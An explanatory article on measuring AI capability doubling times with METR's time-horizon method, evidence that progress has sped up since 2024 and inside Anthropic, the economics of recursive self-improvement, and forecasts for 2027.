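# When AI capability doubles in months: what a shrinking doubling time means for economic planning, jobs, regulation and safety testing

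## What does it mean for AI capability to double, and for the doubling time to shrink?

The doubling time of artificial intelligence (AI) capability is the time it takes for a stated measure of what AI systems can do to double. Engineers have long described other technologies this way. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, saw the density of components on a computer chip doubling roughly every year, and his observation, known as Moore's law, held up for more than 50 years. What an AI model can do is harder to measure than the number of components on a chip, and for years developers compared models by their scores on tests that stopped being informative once the models got good at them.

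The measure that has since become widely used is based on human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times people on tasks, then finds how long a task can be before AI models start to fail at it. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its notes on a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time closer to three months for models released since 2024. Laws, power plants and degree courses take years to complete, so the length can double several times before any of them is finished.

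### Timing people, testing models, fitting a curve

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes just under an hour. Making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

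To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The founding study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others and it does not want them to dominate the estimate, one of its researchers told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing and uses expert guesses instead.

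These people start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" on this scale may therefore take 7 to 24 minutes for someone who already knows the work.

METR then connects each model to software that gives it tools, runs it six times on every task, and uses a program to score each result. The tasks are therefore verifiable, meaning that a machine can check the results quickly.

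The last step is a curve of success against task length. METR fits a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. The neat symmetry comes from the formula. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, concedes that two parameters cannot fit both ends of the curve separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can see its 80% horizon fall.

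The horizon measures difficulty, and an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also have a success rate well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ by field, and METR later found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

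Filan questioned whether the time a task takes people is a fair measure of its difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, yet the second seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models were already solving olympiad problems that very few people can solve, while struggling with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thinks length captures something closer to the number of steps a task requires, though he called this speculative. His view fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that human time predicts model success well enough to support a trend over six years.

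### Why the slope is firmer than any single point

Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer measures differences between them. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

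The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because errors that scale every horizon equally cancel out. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double, but the ratio between any two models would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

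Errors in human task times distort the measured doubling time if they grow with task length. In its January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes people, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. A run of quick doublings can mean that models are in a range where difficulty rises little with task length.

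### Hours can double, index points cannot

Task length in hours and computing power both have a true zero, meaning no time or no computation, so one amount can be twice another whatever the unit. A four-hour task, for example, takes twice as long as a two-hour one whether one counts in minutes or in working weeks. It therefore makes sense to give a doubling time for either measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score per model. The zero of that score is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale, so ratios between scores are not meaningful. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, scores of 100 and 150 would become 200 and 250, and the ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 even though the models had not changed. The difference would still be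 50 points. Progress on the ECI can therefore be compared in points per year, but not in doubling times.

Claims about acceleration often compare a new rate of progress with an old one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as a line getting about twice as steep, or two years of progress in one. A model at the end of such a year is roughly as capable as a model built a year later would have been at the old pace, which is not the same as being twice as capable as a model at the start of the year.

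The two scales do connect, loosely. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay that doubts both measures as guides to real work. At that exchange rate, 10 points a year means two doublings a year, a doubling time of six months, and 20 points a year means three months. Twice the slope on the index is half the doubling time on the horizon. (Twice the *score*, say from 150 to 300, would be 30 doublings and a horizon a billion times longer.)

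So steady progress in one unit can be exponential progress in the other. METR's curve ties success to the logarithm of task length, so if a model family improves by equal steps on that scale, its horizon grows by equal multiples. Whether the exponential matters outside the test depends on what each extra doubling makes possible in practice. According to METR's note on limits, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

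### The arithmetic

With a constant doubling time T, a quantity grows over a period L by the factor

2^(L/T)

If each doubling takes only a fraction r of the time the last one took, the first n doublings take T + rT + r²T + … , which adds up to T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). Solving for n gives the number of doublings in a period L:

n = ln(1 − L(1 − r)/T) / ln r

and growth by the factor 2ⁿ. Take 24 months as an example. The first case below uses the seven months of METR's original trend, the second uses 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise every year, and the third starts at 3.6 months with r = 0.9, so that every doubling is 10% quicker than the one before.

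| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth after 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 3.4 | 3 times | 11 times | 20 times |
| 3.6 months, constant | 6.7 | 10 times | 100 times | 320 times |
| 3.6 months at first, r = 0.9 | 10.4 | 14 times | 1,400 times | 130,000 times |

A one-hour horizon would become 11 hours, two and a half working weeks, or about eight working months. After the first year, the second and third cases would differ only as 10 hours differs from 14. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so AI could follow the steepest path for a year without a planner being able to tell.

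The third case also cannot continue indefinitely. As n grows, the total time approaches T/(1 − r), here 36 months, with infinitely many doublings before that date. By month 35 the growth factor is already about 17 billion. Training a model takes time and chips, so the formula must fail before month 36, but it can't be used to predict when. METR does see an argument for growth faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything people can do would have no upper limit on task length, and so an infinite horizon. Its abilities would still be finite, but this scale could no longer measure them. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that the scale loses its meaning somewhere past a year, because long projects may split into pieces that one person could finish in a year.

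Forecasts depend heavily on r. In the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing a parameter similar to r can move the predicted arrival of an AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. According to METR's note, there is little data to estimate this parameter.

### Counting doublings per response

Response time is the time from a change in AI capability until an institution's response takes effect. It is the total time needed to detect the change, decide on a response, implement it and have it take effect. If a regulator needs three months to establish that models have acquired a dangerous skill, nine to agree on a rule, and six to hire inspectors and write guidance, and companies then take another six to comply, the response time is 24 months. For detection alone, METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its tests on a new model, and publication can come much later.

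Dividing response time by doubling time, L/T, gives the number of doublings that pass during one response. For the imagined regulator, this is 3.4 at a doubling time of seven months and 6.7 at 3.6 months. With the shorter doubling time, the regulator would have to finish in about 12 months to get back to 3.4 doublings. Instant detection would save three months, which still leaves 5.8 doublings.

When the doubling time is shrinking, L/T gives too few doublings, and the formula for n has to replace it. A response of the same length then spans more doublings the later it begins. On the r = 0.9 path, capability doubles 3.8 times during a one-year response that begins today and 6.6 times during one that begins a year from now.

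### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

The doubling time measures how fast capability grows, meaning what the best models can do in a test. Diffusion, the spread of a capability into everyday use by firms, governments and households, has its own speed. So does the economic effect, the resulting change in output, prices, wages and jobs.

A horizon can double without any increase in adoption. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range in May 2026, at roughly 16 hours, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record alone would not persuade companies to hand control to AI. Reliability is one reason, since METR's note estimates that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. A firm with such a task still has no reason to automate it when the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but may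 do so when the rate rises from 97% to 99%. Adoption can therefore stay flat through several doublings and then rise sharply.

Even when people fully adopt AI, its economic effect can grow more slowly than its capability. Suppose AI takes over a task that fills a fifth of someone's week, and does it instantly and for free. The rest of that person's work takes as long as before, so their output can rise by at most a quarter, and further doublings of AI capability on the same task won't raise it any more.

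The right T to divide L by therefore depends on what the institution must respond to. A safety tester must respond to capability, since a model that can break into computer systems can do so on the day it comes out. An unemployment office must respond to the economic effect, which may arrive years later, or all at once if AI becomes reliable enough for many employers at the same time. Dividing the length of a four-year training course by METR's doubling time gives the number of times the test measure will double before graduation. How much the graduates' job market will have changed by then depends on the two slower speeds.

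## How fast is AI capability improving, and has the pace itself increased?

The doubling time has fallen from METR's original seven months to between three and just over four for recent models, so more doublings now pass during one institutional response. Most of the change dates from 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025 inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but there is less public evidence for it because Anthropic has kept most of the evidence confidential.

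### From seven months to three or four

Kwa and colleagues estimated the seven-month doubling time in 2025 by fitting a single exponential to 13 models released since 2019. To check this estimate, they left out tasks that take a person under a minute and looked only at 2023 to 2025. The growth rate stayed within 11% of the original. They also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, the doubling time was even shorter, possibly because the people who estimated its task lengths underestimated the easy ones.

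Kwa and colleagues already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, to a doubling roughly every three to five months, but they had only six data points. For its revision of January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-estimated 14 of the 33 earlier models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, but the recent trend became steeper. The doubling time was now 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. For the whole series since 2019 it was 196 days, not far from the original seven months. Because the 196-day figure includes the faster recent period, the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than that.

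In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This matters when quoting a single model's horizon but barely changes the trend. About eight doublings of 89 days fit into the two years from the start of 2024, and a 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling. The correction would therefore raise the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

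The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Estimate | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 50% | about 7 months | One rate for a period in which the pace may have changed |
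| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 196 days (6.4 months) | The same |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 50% | 131 days (4.3 months) | Mixes models from before and after the reasoning models |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 89 days (2.9 months) | Shortest period, so the newest and least certain horizons weigh most |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | up to spring 2026 | 80% | 4.2 months | Uses METR's measurements, so it is not an independent check |

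A rough calculation shows how much the recent doubling time depends on the newest models. In Lee's rounded figures, GPT-4 (March 2023) could do 4-minute tasks, OpenAI's first reasoning model o1 (December 2024) could do 40-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) could do 12-hour tasks. The horizon therefore rose tenfold in the first 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months, and 18-fold in the next 14, doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the second doubling time anywhere from 4.8 months down to 2.1. Even 4.8 months is faster than 6.3, so the speed-up since 2024 probably isn't an accident of one measurement, though its size could be. Lee was unsure only about the last jump, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which doubled the horizon in two months. He thought nobody could yet say whether it was real or a statistical artefact.

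By then METR needed harder tasks, since even its expanded set was "nearly saturated", according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It published results on longer tasks in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A poor result on one date doesn't show how fast models are improving, and they may be improving quickly at judgment from a low starting point. But the doubling times in the table come from tasks that a program can score, so they don't measure how fast judgment is improving.

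### One step up, or a pace that keeps rising?

A doubling time may fall once and then hold steady, or it may keep shrinking. On a chart that gives every doubling the same height, the first case looks like a straight line followed by a steeper one, and the second looks like a curve that keeps bending upwards.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date,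 and checked how well each one predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

For three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This would mean that the pace increased once and then stayed constant. But for any one measure, several of the bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely or rule out a doubling time that was still shrinking. Epoch's later ECI figures fit a single increase better. In September 2026 it put the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, so the best public models had stayed close to the steeper line.

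Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers have made a special effort. Programs can check the answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But WeirdML is also scored by machine, so automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. How closely a test resembles what developers train for seems to matter as well. It is also possible that progress on WeirdML did speed up but the change went undetected, because the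 test has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

An industry-wide trend can also steepen when no company has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counted grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. The total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. A chart of the best available models could steepen in the same way if a company whose models were improving faster took the lead. Following a single company over time avoids this problem.

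### What METR found inside Anthropic

AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in an earlier reference period. Outsiders usually have to infer it from released models, although companies use newer ones internally. METR examined Anthropic's own records at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free use of models from the companies it evaluates.

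According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic used it, headcounts, the volume of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration often met with the METR team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

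METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

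METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer models that the public had not seen, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reported. With released models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's own figures were consistent with that reading. Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above the old trend line, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. The unreleased models make the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

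Based on more than the index alone, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, but also that automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

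As for the cause, METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with great uncertainty, and believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. The 80% applies to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.2. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI has mainly helped by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

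Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. A large gain for individuals also becomes a small gain for the whole company, because engineering is only one part of research labour. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives an earlier and lower figure, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Better algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. So a company whose staff really were 12 times as productive could still be progressing only twice as fast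 as before.

Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the project's terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, a fact METR had kept the right to disclose. METR adds that much of the removed material was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

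Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress. METR's review of an earlier document is some evidence against this. KSL reported that METR read public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. The 80% depends much more on trust in METR's judgment than the ratio of 1.9 does, since the ratio comes with a named index and an error range.

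### Catching up, a slow start, or more money?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* accepts that Anthropic sped up but attributes much of the gain to its catching up with the frontier. A company that trails its rivals can adopt methods they have already shown to work, so it can improve faster than the field without anyone having found a faster way to do research. The steady 14 points a year on Epoch's index of public models would fit this explanation. But catching up explains late 2025 better than the months that followed. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader on METR's tasks, so Anthropic was no longer behind on that measure, and the unreleased models that raised the estimate came later still.

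The ratio also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI may have had such a lull. It has published a series showing how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 did little better on this measure than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that clear gains returned only with GPT-5.3. If pretraining at Anthropic also stalled and then recovered, some of the doubling is a return to normal. But the series leaves out the later stages of training, which thezvi thinks produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Epoch also found that progress across the industry was faster after April 2024 than before. METR's reference period starts in March 2024, so it already includes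 the arrival of reasoning models and the faster progress across the field.

The choice of reference period matters in practice because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on it. The threshold, set in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for handling dangerous capabilities, is met when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for this. Progress must be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. But if the months before October 2025 were slow by Anthropic's own standards, progress at twice the rate of those months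 would not meet the threshold.

It is harder to settle how much of the acceleration came from higher spending. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding on compute only partly answers the question because it concerns the growth of *training* compute, and companies can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. If Anthropic pays for a thousand agents to test research ideas, an economist may count the spending as an additional input, while METR may count the results as AI's contribution. They could both be right about most of the same speed-up. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a speed-up that depends on ever larger budgets will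 last only as long as the budgets keep growing.

### What a doubled pace would do to the doubling time

METR's result is a ratio of slopes on an index, while institutions need to know how many months a doubling takes. At the rough rate of five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon, a rise of s points a year implies a doubling time in months of

T = 12 × 5 / s = 60/s

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's trend line rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. If an AECI point is worth the same as an ECI point, that is 2.7 doublings a year, or one every 4.4 months. A rate 1.9 times as high, about 26 points a year, would shorten the doubling time to 2.3 months. METR's confidence interval for this multiple, 1.5 to 2.8, gives doubling times of 2.9 to 1.6 months, and its broader range of 1.3 to 3 gives 3.4 to 1.5 months.

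The direction is more certain than the number of months. The five-point rule comes from Epoch's public index and models that METR has tested, whereas the AECI consists mostly of Anthropic's own benchmarks. Few results connect the two, so their scores are not directly comparable, as hugobowne notes, and a point on one may be worth more or less than a point on the other. The rule may also fail for longer tasks, because the extra ability needed for each doubling may change. If a doubling takes eight points instead of five, the doubling time is 3.7 months rather than 2.3.

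*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on the index into about 2.9 doublings of the 50% horizon within two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, this gave 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. That is far beyond the range of METR's own tests, which ended at about 16 hours, so METR could neither confirm the figure nor rule it out.

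## What could make the doubling time keep shrinking, and what could stop it?

If AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, as METR believes, it could cause more. A better model helps researchers find improvements sooner, and those improvements go into the next model, which helps researchers even more. Writers call this recursive self-improvement, and they use the term for anything from programmers using a coding assistant to an AI designing its successor alone. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the doubling time keeps shrinking depends largely on which effect is stronger.

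*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this contest as a condition that can be compared with data. It came out on 15 September, seven weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Two of its nine authors, including lead author Tom Cunningham, work at METR.

### How one improvement leads to the next

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency. One training method is twice as efficient as another if it produces an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, by a factor of 700.

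A more efficient method produces a more capable model from the same chips. That model then works alongside human researchers, and the improvements they find raise efficiency again. Even without help from AI, past discoveries can speed up research by giving researchers better tools, or slow it by leaving them with only the hard problems.

Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a laboratory hires 10% more staff and finds 5% more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make a model 2% more capable, and that a 1% more capable model raises the monthly output of improvements by 0.3%. Through AI, then, 1% better algorithms raise that output by 0.6%. If the direct effect of past discoveries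 adds another 0.2%, the total is 0.8%. In symbols,

E = a + b × c

where a is the direct effect (0.2), b is the effect of capability on research (0.3), and c is the effect of algorithms on capability (2).

If E is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If E is exactly 1, a 10% rise in efficiency also increases the monthly improvements by 10%, so the growth rate stays the same. If E is 0.8, the improvements grow by only 8%, so the growth rate falls.

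If E stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. For each doubling to be 10% quicker than the last, E must be about 1.15. If E is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer. Economists have found the direct effect to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has required more and more researchers. For AI research to be different, the route through capability has to make up the shortfall.

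### 15% needed, 9% estimated

Cunningham and colleagues quantified the condition using estimates that algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year while companies were also tripling their research staff and chips. Each doubling of efficiency had therefore required a doubling of research effort to keep the pace constant. If companies stop adding staff and chips, progress can continue at that pace only if each doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to make research about twice as productive.

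A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. Research productivity must therefore rise by roughly 15% per point. The calculation is

1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

where 1 is the return to research (efficiency grows as fast as research effort), 0.15 is the gain in research per ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, the base of natural logarithms.

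They then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

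The 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and staff time is only one of the things research needs. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on staff merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. If the gain over the same 16 points were twofold instead of fourfold, it would be about 4% per point.

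However, an average can understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff claimed in October was double what they had claimed a few months earlier. To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have had to double within about five points of progress, which Anthropic's models gain in a little over two months at their recent pace. The claimed doubling may have taken longer than that, so even these very optimistic self-reports do not clearly meet the threshold.

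The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates range from 3 to 10 times a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, also cite an estimate of 6 times. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
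|---|---|
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the 9% estimate is right at the threshold. But a threefold improvement fits the index better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Combined with threefold better algorithms, that should add about 16 ECI points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured. Tenfold better algorithms should add 24. However, this check depends on how fast training compute is growing, and there has been little public data on that since 2024.

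### A doubled pace without a runaway

METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before may seem to contradict a loop strength below 1, but it doesn't. A weaker loop also speeds up progress, just by a limited amount. With a strength of 0.6, a 10% improvement leads to about 6% more, which leads to 3.6% more, and so on, up to about 25% in total. In general the loop multiplies the original gain by

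1 / (1 − s)

where s is its strength. The same factor applies to the pace of progress in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if elasticities are constant and people, chips and training runs keep growing at steady rates. With s at 0.6, progress would settle at 2.5 times the pace it would have had without AI's help. The doubling time would fall to 40% of its old length and then stop shrinking.

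An even weaker loop could explain METR's numbers. A pace of about 2, against about 1.2 without AI, means that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a loop strength of 0.4 is enough to produce that speedup. A stronger loop could also explain it, because an improvement helps with research only after it has gone into a model that researchers use. If the strength is above 1, the speedup could be 1.7 now and still be growing towards a much larger figure. The pace over the coming year would help show which is right, since it should level off if the loop is weak and keep rising if it is strong.

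The size of the speed-up also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure being lower: earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

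### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters are calling for one.

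They used several methods:

| What the method extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
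| The project's own simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

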